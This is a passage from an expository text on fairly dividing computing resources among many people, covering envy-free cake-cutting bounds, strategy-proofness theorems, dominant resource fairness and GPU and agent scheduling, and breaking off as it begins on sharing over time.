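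A method that makes no random choices can't do much better. Edmonds and Pruhs proved in *Cake Cutting Really Is Not a Piece of Cake* that any such method needs on the order of n log n queries, even if people may receive scattered pieces and the shares need only be roughly fair. In *No, Cake Cutting Really is a Piece of Cake*, Arndt, Moseley and colleagues (2026) found a method that needs only on the order of n cuts, which Even and Paz had thought impossible. But it also needs on the order of n² evaluations, so it would be a bad choice for billions of people if they found cuts and evaluations equally burdensome.

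Even and Paz's method can still leave people envious. Cleo values the first 40 years at 50 points and has to share them with Bram. If her other 50 points are all on years 40 to 70, she values Ada's share at 50 and her own at less than 50.

### Three people without envy

John Selfridge and John Conway independently found an envy-free method for three people in the 1960s. Suppose Ada, Bram and Cleo are using it to divide another period of computing time, and each has 90 points.

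1. Ada cuts the period into early, middle and late stretches, each worth 30 points to her.
2. Bram values the early stretch at 15, the middle at 30 and the late at 45. He trims his favourite, the late stretch, until it is worth 30 to him, the same as his second choice. The system sets the trimmings aside.
3. Cleo chooses first. She values the early stretch at 20, the middle at 25 and what is left of the late stretch at 30, so she takes the late one. Bram chooses next and takes the middle stretch. (If Cleo had left the trimmed stretch, he would have had to take it.) Ada gets the early one.
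4. The system still has to divide the trimmings. Bram cuts them into three parts worth 5 points each to him. Cleo values the parts at 9, 4 and 2, while Ada values them at 2, 4 and 6.
5. Cleo chooses first again and takes the part she values at 9. Ada takes the one she values at 6, and Bram gets the remaining part.

Each row shows how one person values all three final shares:

| | Ada's share | Bram's share | Cleo's share |
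|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 36 | 34 | 20 |
| Bram | 20 | 35 | 35 |
| Cleo | 22 | 29 | 39 |

Nobody prefers another person's share. Cleo chose first both times. Bram had made two stretches equally good, so one was still available on his turn, and he values all three parts of the trimmings equally.

Ada can't envy Cleo, even though Cleo chooses before her when they divide the trimmings. Even if Cleo got all the trimmings, she would have only the whole late stretch, which Ada values at 30 points, the same as the early stretch she already has. If Bram had taken the trimmed stretch, he and Cleo would have swapped roles when dividing the trimmings.

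The method needs at most five cuts, according to Gasarch (2026) in *Matching Upper and Lower Bounds on Discrete Envy-Free Cake Cutting*. It needs at most 14 queries, according to the paper on four agents.

### From three people to any number

Ada's protection against envying Cleo is the basis of the methods for larger groups. One person dominates another if

value of own share − value of the other's share ≥ value of the leftover cake

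where all three values are the first person's own. Someone who dominates everyone still dividing the leftovers can take their share and leave. The difficulty is to reach that position. Ye and Bai (2026), in *Cutting Down the Tower*, point out that a person's lead over somebody else may be arbitrarily small, so it could take arbitrarily many steps to make the leftovers smaller than the lead.

In 1995, Steven Brams and Alan Taylor found a method that always finishes, for any number of people. But the number of cuts has no upper limit, even for a fixed number of people. As Gasarch explains, for any number of cuts you name, some set of preferences would make the method use at least that many.

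Aziz and Mackenzie (2016), in *A Discrete and Bounded Envy-Free Cake Cutting Protocol*, found the first envy-free method with a limit on queries that depends only on the number of people, n. The limit was n raised to the power n repeatedly, in a tower of six n's. Two people need only two queries, but for them the formula gives a number whose count of digits is itself nearly 20,000 digits long. Psomas (2026), in *Cutting a Cake For Human Consumption*, reports that two other researchers found a five-person counterexample to an early version of the method, after which Aziz and Mackenzie changed it. Psomas knows of no error in the revised version.

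The best lower bound at the time was far smaller than the tower. Ariel Procaccia had proved in 2009 that every envy-free method needs at least on the order of n² queries. Roughly, if someone has answered too few queries, most of what they value could still lie in another person's share, so the method can't guarantee they feel no envy.

Georgy Sokolov narrowed the gap in 2023, and then researchers using AI closed it within a few months in 2026:

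| Date | Result | Order of queries for n people |
|---|---|---|
| 1995 | Brams and Taylor | Always finite, but with no upper limit |
| 2016 | Aziz and Mackenzie | A tower of six n's |
| 2023 | Sokolov | About n to the power 8n² |
| September 2026 | Ye and Bai | 2ⁿ times a fixed power of n |
| October 2026 | Mackenzie and Suzuki | About n³⁰ on average, using random choices |
| November 2026 | Aziz | n⁶ log n |
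| December 2026 | Eleven researchers and GPT-6.2 Astra | n³, with a proof that this is the minimum |

Aziz (2026), in *A Deterministic Polynomial-Query Protocol for Envy-Free Cake Cutting*, repeats a round of four steps:

1. One person cuts the leftover cake into n pieces of equal value to them. The system trims some of the pieces and gives one to each person, so that nobody envies anybody.
2. The system looks for a group that everyone outside it dominates. If there is one, the outsiders leave with their shares, and the group divides the leftovers among themselves.
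3. If there is no such group, the system looks for someone with a lead over a person they do not yet dominate. It may have to pass the new pieces around a circle of people to create such a lead, which can cause a little envy.
4. The system removes this envy by adding more cake to everyone's share and trimming again. It puts small buffers of leftover cake in front of each share, so that the trimming uses up only the buffers. This also shrinks the leftovers until they are worth less than the lead, which therefore becomes domination.

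Every round that reaches the last step adds at least one pair in which one person dominates the other. There are at most n² such pairs, so the process must end.

Older methods needed so many queries partly because they tried every possible order of people and pieces when trimming. Aziz's method considers all the ways of matching people to pieces together, and each failed test rules out at least half of those remaining. With ten people, there are about 3.6 million possible matchings, but the method needs at most 22 rounds of testing.

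*Tight Deterministic Bounds for Exact Envy-Free Cake Cutting* (Ye, 2026) made the last improvement. It names no human author of its text, but Gasarch reports that eleven researchers, including Aziz, Mackenzie and Procaccia, produced it with OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its method permanently settles each comparison between a person and a share, using about n queries on average. There are about n² comparisons, so the total is on the order of n³ queries. The paper also proves that no method without random choices can do better, even if everyone values the cake almost evenly.

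For 8.2 billion people, n³ is about 5.5 × 10²⁹ queries. At one answer a second, each person would need about two trillion years to answer their share. Random choices might reduce the number, but *The Query Complexity of Envy-Free Division* (Farhadi and Hajiaghayi, 2026) proves a lower bound which implies that a randomized method that always succeeds still needs at least n(n − 1)/2 queries on average when everyone happens to value the cake evenly. That is about 4.1 billion queries per person, which would take 130 years at one a second. If the system has to question people directly, it can give the whole world proportional shares in half an hour, but exactly envy-free shares would take longer than a lifetime.

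People might also want to understand the method that decides their share. Psomas argues that researchers need an understandable method more than a faster one, and used AI models to look for one whose proof could fit in a single lecture. The models drafted all the proofs, and Psomas checked every line and rejected some faster methods as too complicated. The resulting method needs about 2 raised to a multiple of n log n queries, far more than Aziz's. The method of Even and Paz is even easier to understand, since each person can check at every round that their own group's part was worth enough to them.

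### One unbroken piece each

A person whose simulation can't be interrupted needs a single block of time. There is always an envy-free way to divide the cake into one unbroken piece per person, but Walter Stromquist proved in 2008 that no method is guaranteed to find it with a finite number of queries when there are three or more people.

The proof uses preferences that allow no error in the cuts. Suppose that at one pair of cuts, Ada likes the left and middle pieces equally and prefers both to the right one. Bram likes the middle and right pieces equally and prefers both to the left, while Cleo likes the left and right equally and prefers both to the middle. Ada can take the left piece, Bram the middle and Cleo the right. But if the left piece grows even slightly at the expense of the middle, Ada and Cleo both want it. If the middle grows at the expense of the left, Ada and Bram both want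 the middle. Moving the other cut also makes two people want the same piece, so the system has to find both cut points exactly.

A finite number of answers reveals each person's values at only a finite number of points. Stromquist showed that, however many questions the system has asked, some valuations still fit all the answers and require a cut at a point that nobody has marked. The system can get closer and closer to the right cuts, but it can never be sure of reaching them.

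The result depends on allowing no envy at all. Suppose instead that everyone's total is 1 point and that a person may value someone else's piece at up to ε points more than their own. Mackenzie and Suzuki's paper on connected pieces shows that the system then needs at most on the order of log²(1/ε) queries for five people, but at least on the order of 1/ε^(1/3) for seven or more. If ε is 10⁻³⁰, these bounds are roughly ten thousand and ten billion queries, ignoring constant factors. Nobody yet knows which of the two bounds holds for six people.

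Most people sharing with one other claimant would accept a tolerance of one part in a thousand, but among billions of claimants that tolerance would be useless because it far exceeds a fair share, which is only about 10⁻¹⁰ of the total.

Ye and Bai note that bounded methods can give everyone an unbroken piece of some value, without envy, if the system may discard the rest of the cake.

### How people can gain by lying

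All these methods assume that people answer honestly. In cut-and-choose, Ada got 50 points by cutting honestly. If she knew what Bram wanted, she could cut at year 13 instead of year 50. Bram values the first 13 years at 52 points, so he would take them and leave her with 87 years.

Ada might gain by lying even if she doesn't know Bram's preferences. If she cuts honestly, she gets 50 points whatever he does, but if she cuts off a tiny sliver and he happens to want it, she gets almost everything. *Obvious Manipulations in Cake-Cutting* (2019) calls methods with this sort of flaw obviously manipulable and shows that several classic methods have it. It also finds a proportional method without this flaw, in which the person with the leftmost mark leaves with the piece up to that mark. An honest person could get nearly the whole cake if the others left with slivers, so lying can't offer a much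 better best case. But people who know one another's preferences can still gain by lying.

Simina Brânzei and Peter Bro Miltersen proved a "dictatorship theorem" for strategy-proof methods in the query model. Under mild technical conditions, any such method for two people that makes no random choices must give the whole cake to the same person every time. With three or more people, it must leave at least one of them with nothing.

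The basic idea of the proof is that if two people both get some cake, one of them must have marked the border between their shares, and could have moved the mark slightly in their own favour. The only way to remove that temptation is to have no border. The full proof also has to deal with later questions that depend on where the mark is. With three people, someone who gets no cake can mark a border between the other two and has no reason to lie.

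The problem remains even if people report their complete valuations instead of answering particular questions. Menon and Larson (2017) showed in *Deterministic, Strategyproof, and Fair Cake Cutting* that no strategy-proof rule without random choices can be even roughly proportional if it never wastes cake. Tao (2021) proved in *On Existence of Truthful Fair Cake Cutting Mechanisms* that such a rule cannot be exactly proportional even if it may throw some of the cake away.

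Tao's proof needs only two people. It starts from a simple case and changes one person's valuation at a time. Each new division must be proportional, and the person whose valuation changed must not have preferred it to the old division before the change, because then they could have got it by lying. After a few changes, no division meets all the requirements.

Some rules get around this theorem. Tao found one that is strategy-proof and envy-free when everyone's valuation decreases in steps, as it might if everyone preferred to have computing time sooner. Another of Tao's rules is always envy-free and makes lying risky, because any lie that might help a person could also leave them with less than 1/n of the value.

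The system could also use a lottery. It is always possible to divide the cake into n bundles that everyone values at exactly 1/n according to their reports. If the system then hands out the bundles at random, each person can expect 1/n of the cake by their true values, whether they lie or not. Nobody who reported honestly would envy anyone, but unusual tastes would not benefit anyone. Bram would get 50 points instead of the 87.5 he got from cut-and-choose.

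### If the system already knows what everyone wants

Brânzei and Miltersen's theorem and Tao's, like Hurwicz's, would not limit an AI system that could read everyone's valuations, and neither would the minimum numbers of queries. If the system has everyone's valuations written out as a series of steps, it can cut the cake wherever anyone's valuation changes, treat each stretch as a separate resource and calculate an equal-budget market. No one would then envy anyone else's share, though the shares might be in a great many pieces. *Cake Cutting Algorithms for Piecewise Constant and Piecewise Uniform Valuations* (2013) studies methods of this kind.

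A system might know people well enough to predict their answers without having a full record of their valuations. It could then send all 5.5 × 10²⁹ queries to its models of them. If each answer took a million billion bit erasures, at the theoretical minimum energy for room temperature, one person's share of the Sun's output could power all the answers in about a year. The lower bound would therefore rule out questioning real people but not simulating their answers.

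Stromquist's theorem is also about queries, but unbroken pieces remain a problem even when the system has a short description of everybody's valuation. Mackenzie and Suzuki showed that a computer can quickly find a nearly envy-free division into unbroken pieces for up to five people. With seven or more, the calculation is at least as hard as several problems that nobody knows how to solve quickly. With thirteen, it is as hard as finding the fixed points that mathematicians use to prove that an envy-free division exists. A system serving billions of people would do better to make their simulations easy to pause, so that it could give each person several separate blocks of time.

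### The price of fairness

Even if we knew exactly how much each person values each part of the cake, dividing it fairly can still lower people's total welfare. The price of fairness measures this loss. It is the highest total value that any division could achieve, divided by the highest total that a fair division could achieve. The comparison makes sense only if everyone has the same number of points to spread over the whole cake.

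For two people, the highest possible total value is at most about 7% more than the best fair total, whether "fair" means proportional or envy-free.

The price of proportionality can be much larger for bigger groups. Suppose 100 people each spread 100 points over a cake with ten equal regions, according to how much they value each part. Ten are specialists, who can each use only one region, and no two can use the same one. The other 90 are generalists, who value every part of the cake equally. Giving each specialist their whole region achieves a total of 1,000 points, but the generalists get nothing. In a proportional division, each generalist must get at least 1% of the cake, which leaves at most a tenth of it for the specialists. The specialists would then get 10 points each and the generalists 1 point each, for a total of 190. The price is therefore 1,000/190, or about 5.3.

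With n people, √n of whom are specialists, the same example gives a price slightly above √n/2. We can use a market with equal budgets to prove that the price can't be much higher. Suppose the points are scaled so that the whole cake is worth 1 to each person, and each person has a budget of 1/n, so the prices of all the cake add up to 1. Let uᵢ be the value to person i of their share in the market, and let U be the sum of these values.

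1. Person i gets n × uᵢ points per token, and no other piece offers them more than that.
2. Suppose that the division with the highest total gives person i a piece that would cost pᵢ in the market. They value it at no more than n × uᵢ × pᵢ, and also at no more than 1, so its value is at most √(n × uᵢ × pᵢ).
3. The prices pᵢ add up to at most 1. By a standard inequality (Cauchy–Schwarz), the values in the previous step therefore add up to at most √n × √U.
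4. Everyone gets at least 1/n in the market, so U is at least 1 and √U is no more than U. The highest possible total is therefore at most √n × U.

Since the market division is both envy-free and proportional, requiring either kind of fairness reduces the greatest possible total value by a factor of at most √n. For 8.2 billion people, the worst-case factor is between about 45,000 and 91,000.

These figures describe preferences chosen to maximize how much fairness reduces the total. If everyone's tastes were the same, every complete division would have the same total, so fairness would not reduce it. The total also depends on counting each person's points equally. In this example, the loss falls on the specialists. Each could use all of one region, which the generalists value no more than any other, but a fair division leaves each specialist with only a tenth of it and nothing else they can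 use.

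## Dominant resource fairness: dividing processors, memory and energy together

Cake-cutting adds up the values of the pieces a person receives, which doesn't work for resources that are useful only in combination. A processor needs memory to hold what it is working on, and both need energy, so someone whose quota was all processors could not run a world.

The system could bundle the resources into identical packages and give everyone the same number. Data centres have done this with Hadoop and Dryad, two programs for running large jobs across many computers. Both divided each machine into "slots" with a fixed amount of processing and memory, then shared out the slots as if they were a single resource. Ghodsi, Zaharia and colleagues (2011), in *Dominant Resource Fairness*, studied a cluster of 2,000 machines at Facebook and found that most tasks either left part of a slot idle or needed more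 than it held. Changing the number of slots did not solve this, because with few slots per machine much of the hardware sat idle, and with many, tasks ran out of memory and slowed one another down.

Users also gamed such systems. Ghodsi and colleagues mention a cloud provider with separate quotas for "map" and "reduce" tasks, the two stages of a Hadoop job. Users who found the map quota too low disguised their map tasks as reduce tasks. A search company gave dedicated machines to anyone who could use them heavily, so some users ran pointless loops to keep them busy.

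### Raising everyone's share together

Ghodsi and colleagues proposed a rule for people with Leontief preferences, who want resources in fixed proportions and can't use more of one without more of the others. Suppose Ruth and Kofi share 9 processors and 18 units of memory. Everyone in Ruth's world remembers everything, so each unit of activity, such as one simulated town, takes 1 processor and 4 units of memory. Kofi's world has violent storms simulated in detail, so each unit of activity takes 3 processors and 1 unit of memory.

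A person's dominant share is the largest fraction of any one resource that they hold. A unit of activity in Ruth's world takes a ninth of the processors and two-ninths of the memory, so her dominant resource is memory. Kofi's is processors, since he needs a third of them for each unit but only an eighteenth of the memory. The rule raises both dominant shares at the same pace until something runs out:

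| Dominant share of each | Ruth's activity | Kofi's activity | Processors used | Memory used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.5 | 1 | 4.5 | 7 |
| One half | 2.25 | 1.5 | 6.75 | 10.5 |
| Two thirds | 3 | 2 | 9 | 14 |

The processors run out when both shares reach two-thirds. The middle row also shows what Ruth and Kofi could do if each had half of everything, so the rule gives each of them a third more activity than an even split would. Four units of memory stay idle, but neither person can use them without more processors. If someone needed none of the resource that ran out, their share would keep rising.

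The system does not have to raise the shares gradually. Parkes, Procaccia and Shah (2015), in *Beyond Dominant Resource Fairness*, give a formula for the final share when everyone needs some of every resource:

x = 1 / (the largest, over all resources r, of d₁ᵣ + d₂ᵣ + … + dₙᵣ)

Here dᵢᵣ is the fraction of resource r that person i needs per unit of activity, divided by the fraction they need of their dominant resource. Ruth's numbers are 1/2 for processors and 1 for memory, and Kofi's are 1 and 1/6. The totals are 3/2 for processors and 7/6 for memory, so x is 2/3. Even with 8.2 billion people, computing the totals takes only one addition per person for each resource.

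### Why the rule is fair and rewards honesty

The rule satisfies the sharing incentive and is envy-free, Pareto efficient and strategy-proof. The proofs are short if everyone needs some of every resource.

The sharing incentive holds because nobody uses a larger fraction of any resource than their dominant share. While everyone's dominant share is below 1/n, the n people cannot have used up any resource, so the rule keeps raising the shares until they reach at least 1/n. If every resource were split equally, nobody could use more than 1/n of their dominant resource, so the rule leaves everyone at least as well off as an equal split would.

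Ruth cannot envy Kofi. She holds a fraction x of the memory and he holds no more than x of any resource, so his bundle would not let her run a larger world. The same argument works for any two people.

The allocation is efficient because the shares stop rising only when a resource runs out, and everyone needs that resource. One world could then grow only by taking some of it from another, which would have to shrink.

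To see why the rule is strategy-proof, suppose Kofi lies about his needs and the common share changes from x to x′. If x′ is no larger than x, he gets no more processors than before, and so no more activity. If x′ is larger, everyone else gets more of every resource, including the one that ran out when he was honest, which leaves less of it for him and reduces his activity. For example, if he claimed to need 4 units of memory instead of 1, memory would run out first, the common share would drop to 60%, and he would have 1.8 units of activity instead of 2.

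Hurwicz's theorem about trade between two people does not rule this combination out, because it applies to people like Ann and Ben, who would accept more storage in place of processing. Ruth and Kofi would not accept that swap, so they have fewer ways to lie.

Parkes and colleagues extended the rule to people who need none of some resources and proved that no group can lie in a way that benefits all its members. But one person can still lie to help a friend. In one of their examples, a claimant who needs only memory pretends to need network capacity too. This uses up the network capacity, so the share of a rival who needs it stops growing, and the liar's friend takes the processors the rival would have used. The friend's share rises from a half to two-thirds, and the liar loses nothing.

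### Two rules that lack one of these properties

Asset fairness adds up the fractions of each resource that a person holds and gives everyone the same total. Ghodsi and colleagues show that it fails the sharing incentive. Suppose Imran and Sofia share 70 processors and 70 units of memory. For each unit of activity, Imran needs 2 processors and 2 units of memory, while Sofia needs 1 processor and 2 units of memory. Asset fairness gives Imran 30 processors and 30 units of memory, and Sofia 20 processors and 40 units of memory. Imran has about 43% of each resource and can run 15 units of activity, but he could have run 17.5 with half of each resource.

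Asset fairness counts the processors Imran uses toward his share, even though 20 other processors are idle. It is still envy-free, efficient and strategy-proof, for much the same reasons as dominant resource fairness. Dominant resource fairness would give each person 17.5 units of activity.

An equal-budget market satisfies the sharing incentive but is not strategy-proof. Ruth and Kofi would do as follows under each rule:

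| Rule | Ruth's activity | Kofi's activity |
|---|---|---|
| Half of everything each | 2.25 | 1.5 |
| Dominant resource fairness | 3 | 2 |
| Asset fairness | 2.52 | 2.16 |
| Equal-budget market, both honest | 4.09 | 1.64 |
| Equal-budget market, Kofi claims to need 2 units of memory | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| Equal-budget market, Kofi claims to need 4 units of memory | 2.25 | 2.25 |

When everyone reports their needs honestly, a processor costs 18 times as much as a unit of memory, so Ruth can run a large world cheaply. If Kofi exaggerates his need for memory, its price rises. Ruth pays most of the increase because she buys most of the memory, and Kofi can then afford more processors.

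The market's one advantage here is that it uses all the memory as well as all the processors. Among billions of claimants, one person's lie would hardly change the prices, so the market would be the better choice if people acted separately. Dominant resource fairness is more useful for a few friends sharing one planet's computers, or for a population whose AI representatives might all tell the same lie.

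### Complaints about the scarce resource

Kofi gets 6 processors and Ruth gets 3, even though processors are the only resource that ran out. Her large share of memory is poor compensation when some of the memory is idle. *No Justified Complaints* (2011) proposes a different test, in which each person must get either everything they want or at least their entitlement of some resource that has run out. If Ruth is entitled to half of everything, this division fails the test because she gets only a third of the processors. The market division passes because both resources run out, and Ruth gets 91% of the memory while Kofi gets 55% of the processors.

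Braik, Fossati and colleagues (2026), in *Dependency-Aware Dominant Resource Fairness for Multi-Tenant Multi-Resource Systems*, raise a similar objection and propose equalising people's shares of the resources that are in short supply. They also criticise dominant resource fairness for letting a person with small needs hold everyone else back, but this criticism applies only to a version that ties everyone's share to that of the person who needs least. Under the original rule, people who have enough stop receiving resources while the others continue to receive more.

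Adding resources can also make someone worse off. Suppose the memory doubles to 36 units. Ruth now needs equal fractions of both resources, so she and Kofi each get half the processors. Her activity rises from 3 to 4.5, but his falls from 2 to 1.5, so his world could shrink.

Ghodsi and colleagues note that every efficient rule with the sharing incentive has this flaw, and Ruth and Kofi are enough to prove it:

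1. With 9 processors and 36 units of memory, half of everything lets Ruth run 4.5 units of activity. Any rule with the sharing incentive must give her at least that much, which leaves Kofi at most 4.5 processors and 1.5 units of activity.
2. With 54 processors and 18 units of memory, half of everything lets Kofi run 9 units. He must get at least half the memory, which leaves Ruth at most 2.25 units of activity.
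3. If extra resources never hurt anyone, Kofi can have had at most 1.5 units and Ruth at most 2.25 with the original 9 processors and 18 units of memory. But that division is inefficient, since both could have had more.

Under dominant resource fairness, if someone gives up their quota and everyone else needs some of every resource, nobody who remains loses anything. The remaining shares are all equal, so one could fall only if they all did, and that would waste resources. Under the market, people who remain can lose, because a departure changes the prices.

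### How much total welfare the rule can lose

Parkes and colleagues measured a person's welfare by the fraction of their dominant resource that they could use. With m resources, total welfare can't exceed m, because people's shares of each resource add up to at most 1.

Suppose 100 people share three resources. Three of the people are specialists who each need a different single resource, and the other 97 need all three resources equally. Giving each specialist all of their resource would bring total welfare to 3. Dominant resource fairness gives everyone a share of 1/98, for a total of about 1.02. As more people who need all three resources join, the total approaches 1. With m resources, the rule can therefore reduce total welfare by almost a factor of m.

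Other fair rules do no better in the worst case. Any rule with the sharing incentive must give each of the 97 at least a hundredth of everything, and a slightly different example gives the same result for envy-freeness. Parkes and colleagues also proved the same result for every strategy-proof rule. They start with n people who all need every resource equally. At most √n of them can hold more than 1/√n of every resource. Anyone else would lie if claiming to be a specialist brought them that much of everything, so a strategy-proof rule cannot let the claim do so. When n is large enough, one person per resource can therefore become a real specialist and still get very little of something they need.

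A factor of m, the number of resources, is small compared with the loss in cake-cutting, where fairness could reduce the total by a factor of tens of thousands for 8.2 billion people. In a world that used processors, memory, energy, storage and network capacity, m would be 5. The measure also treats full use of one resource as equally valuable whoever has it, which many people would dispute.

*Fair and Efficient Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing* (2022) uses a more forgiving comparison, with the highest total that a fair division could achieve. Lou and Luo (2026), in *The Price of Strategyproofness in Fair Multi-Resource Allocation for Cloud Computing*, give an example with three people and two resources. The first two people mainly need processors, and for every 1% of the processors they use, they need 0.4% and 0.2% of the memory respectively. The third mainly needs memory, and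 needs 0.2% of the processors for every 1% of the memory. The dominant shares are as follows:

| | Dominant resource fairness | Highest total with the sharing incentive and no envy |
|---|---|---|
| First person | 45% | 33% |
| Second person | 45% | 51% |
| Third person | 45% | 76% |
| Total | 136% | 161% |

The higher total comes at the expense of the first person, who gets no more than an even split would provide.

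For two resources, Lou and Luo found a rule that keeps all four properties of dominant resource fairness and comes within a factor of 1 + 1/n of the highest fair total, where n is the number of people. With billions of people, it would lose almost nothing. But they proved that for three or more resources, no rule that is strategy-proof and satisfies the sharing incentive can guarantee a loss smaller than a factor of m, the number of resources, even if it uses a lottery. Another team independently settled the case of three resources, and both teams had help from AI. Private worlds need at least three resources (processors, memory and energy), so the two-resource rule would not be enough.

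### Worlds with a minimum size

All these results assume that people can use any fraction of a unit of activity. Someone may find half a town worth having, but probably not half a mind. A mind running at half speed needs half as many processors but just as much memory.

Parkes and colleagues proved that if units of activity can't be split, no rule can be efficient and strategy-proof and also satisfy the sharing incentive. Suppose two people each need slightly more than half the memory to run a world. Only one world fits, so an efficient rule must choose who gets it. The other person can then claim to need exactly half. Under the sharing incentive, the rule must give that person at least half, which leaves too little for the first person's world. To be efficient, it must then give the liar all the memory, since they claim they could run two worlds with it. The liar gains by lying, because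 they now have enough for the world they really wanted.

Efficiency and freedom from envy are also incompatible. If two worlds each need all the memory, either one owner envies the other or nobody gets a world. Parkes and colleagues therefore use a weaker test, which allows a person to envy someone else's share only if the envy would disappear once that share lost enough resources to run one unit of the envious person's own activity.

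The SequentialMinMax rule hands out one unit of activity at a time. It chooses each recipient so that the largest dominant share anyone holds afterwards is as small as possible. The result is efficient and satisfies both the sharing incentive and the weaker envy test, though people can gain by lying. Giving the next unit to whoever has the smallest dominant share instead can fail the sharing incentive.

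### Unequal entitlements and false names

Some people may have larger quotas than others, perhaps as a reward for building the system. Suppose Ruth is entitled to two-thirds of every resource and Kofi to one-third. The rule then raises her dominant share twice as fast as his. Memory runs out when she has 92% of it and he has 46% of the processors, which allows 4.15 units of activity for her and 1.38 for him. If they had split each resource two-thirds to one-third, they would have had 3 and 1.

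Parkes and colleagues proved that the rule's guarantees still hold when people have unequal entitlements, provided the sharing incentive and the envy test are adjusted to match. A person's entitlement can also vary by resource, so someone who had sold part of their claim to sunlight could keep a full claim to matter.

Unequal entitlements can also prevent people from gaining resources by copying themselves. Dominant resource fairness does not stop anyone from using false names, and if Kofi posed as two people, he would get 2.4 units of activity in total and Ruth only 1.8. If Mara and her 90 copies each have a ninety-first of one person's entitlement and need resources in the same proportions, together they get exactly what she would have had alone.

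### Worlds that can swap one resource for another

Ruth's world might not need so much memory. Instead of storing every detail of a forest, her computer could store a short description and recompute the trees whenever somebody walked past. This would save memory but take more processing, so her needs would no longer be in fixed proportions. If the system still gave her resources in the old proportions, it couldn't use less of whichever one was scarcer.

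Zahedi and Lee, in *REF*, used Cobb–Douglas preferences to describe this kind of exchange for the fast memory inside a processor (its cache) and the speed at which it can fetch data from main memory. For processors and memory, they take the form

value = pᵃ × qᵇ

where p is the number of processors and q is the amount of memory. The exponents a and b show how much each resource matters. They can be scaled to add up to 1 without changing which bundles a person prefers.

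Physics gives a neat example. Suppose a computer erases bits at Landauer's minimum energy cost and gets rid of its heat through a radiator. If P is the power supply and A is the area of the radiator, Landauer's principle and the fourth-power law for radiated heat together make the number of erasures per second proportional to

P^(3/4) × A^(1/4)

A person with half as much power could compute just as fast with eight times the radiator area, as long as the computer stayed warmer than its surroundings. This makes energy and matter partly interchangeable.

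Zahedi and Lee's mechanism divides each resource in proportion to people's scaled exponents. Suppose Ruth's exponents are 0.2 for processors and 0.8 for memory, and Kofi's are 0.6 and 0.4. They share the 9 processors in the ratio 0.2 to 0.6, so Ruth gets 2.25 and Kofi gets 6.75. They share the 18 units of memory in the ratio 0.8 to 0.4, so she gets 12 and he gets 6. By their own measures, Ruth is about 10% better off than she would be with half of everything, and Kofi is about 8% better off.

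An equal-budget market would produce the same division, because a person with these preferences spends a fixed fraction of their budget on each resource. The division therefore has the same guarantees, and it is not strategy-proof either. Kofi could gain about 3% by claiming an exponent of 0.44 for processors. But in a group of ten people like Ruth and ten like Kofi, his best lie would gain him only about 0.02%.

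The choice between the two rules depends partly on how easily people can replace one resource with another. Real worlds would probably allow only partial substitution. A computer can recompute a forest instead of storing it, but it still needs some memory, and extra processors don't speed up a calculation that must proceed one step at a time. Braik and colleagues deal with less regular cases by describing how each user's needs depend on one another. In simulations based on Amazon's cloud servers and a mobile phone network, their method wasted up to 60% less than methods that ignored these dependencies.

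### Computers in different places

Dominant resource fairness treats all the hardware as one large computer. Wang, Li and Liang (2014), in *Dominant Resource Fairness in Cloud Computing Systems with Heterogeneous Servers*, show how this can go wrong when the hardware is split across separate machines. Suppose Ruth and Kofi's 9 processors and 18 units of memory are in two machines, one with 1 processor and 14 units of memory and the other with 8 processors and 4 units. Ruth can run at most 2 units of activity even if she has both machines to herself, so the division that gave her 3 is impossible.

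Wang and colleagues' version of the rule equalises dominant shares across all the machines, counting only resources that people can use together. Here it would give Ruth about 1.71 units of activity and Kofi 1.14. This allocation is efficient and envy-free, and the rule is strategy-proof. But Kofi would be better off with half of each machine, which would let him run 1.5 units. The rule guarantees only a weaker form of the sharing incentive, in which people do at least as well as under some equal partition of the pool, though not necessarily the one that splits every machine in half.

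Distance would make this problem much worse for private worlds. Processors orbiting one star can hardly use memory orbiting another if each request takes years to arrive. The system would have to decide which star should host each world, as well as how much of each resource its owner received.

### Where the rule runs today

Ghodsi and colleagues built their rule into Mesos, a program that lets different computing systems share a cluster. In a test with two users, each got about 70% of their dominant resource when one mainly needed memory and the other processors. When both mainly needed processors, each got about half of the processors.

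Versions of the rule now run on AI hardware. *Dominant Resource Fairness (DRF)*, a design document for the cluster job scheduler Kube-Batch, applies it to ordinary processors, memory and graphics processors (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computing. The scheduler gives the next opening to the job with the smallest dominant share. Kueue, which controls when jobs may enter a cluster, also bases its fair sharing on the rule, according to Kunkerkar's *Queue-Theoretic Admission Control for Multi-Tenant GPU Clusters* (2026).

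*DeepShare* (2026) reports, however, that operators still often divide shared GPU clusters into smaller virtual ones with fixed quotas, which makes each user's supply predictable but idle hardware hard to lend out.

Other recent work measures fairness by how much people get done. *eFAIR* (2026) points out that equal shares of hardware can lead to unequal progress. Among existing alternatives, Themis compares when training jobs finish, and Gavel considers how fast each job runs on different chips. *Equinox* (2025) keeps separate scores for users, who want quick answers, and for the operator, who wants to keep the hardware busy.

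In *Towards Fair Resource Sharing in Agentic LLM Serving*, Lee, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied AI agents, programs in which a language model works through a task in many steps. Agents on the same GPUs compete for processing, memory, memory access speed and the links between chips. These resources have different units, and the combined effect of competition for them is hard to measure. Lee and colleagues therefore use time as a common measure, because a shortage of any resource slows an agent down.

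Normalised slowdown compares each agent's progress with what it would have made under perfectly equal sharing. Suppose a task takes 10 minutes on a machine with no other users, and four agents share the machine throughout. With a quarter of the machine, the task should take 40 minutes. If it takes 60, its normalised slowdown is 1.5. The Duru system gives priority to the agents that have fallen furthest behind. In tests, it reduced the normalised slowdown of the worst-served 1% of agents by 44% on average, while completing between 92% and 127% as much work as the best existing system.

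This approach would suit private worlds in some ways. The system could estimate from earlier measurements how long each world's computations would take without competition, so it would not need to ask people what proportions they wanted. Slowdown would also matter less to some owners than it does to a company waiting for an agent to finish. A person who lived entirely inside a simulation would not notice it running at half speed unless they kept in touch with people outside.

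Lee and colleagues' measure also guards against one kind of copying. An agent can start others to help it, but they all divide the share of the agent that began the task, much as Mara's copies would divide one quota. A user could still get more by starting several separate tasks, unless the system also limited each person's total.

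## Karma and token counters: sharing computing power over time

The rules for sharing processors and memory divide what is available now and ignore what people received earlier. But private worlds will need different amounts at different times, and a division that is equal at every moment can still give some people far less than others over a lifetime.

Suppose Ann and Ben share 10 units of computing power per period for ten periods. Ann wants 10 units in each of the first five periods and 5 in each of the last five. Ben's world is paused for the first five periods, so he wants nothing then, but he wants 10 units in each period after that. If the system splits each period's units equally and gives whatever one person does not want to the other, Ann gets all 10 units in each of the first five periods, and each of them gets 5 in each of the last five. If Ann has to give back the share Ben did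 not use, he gets all 10 units in each of the last five periods.

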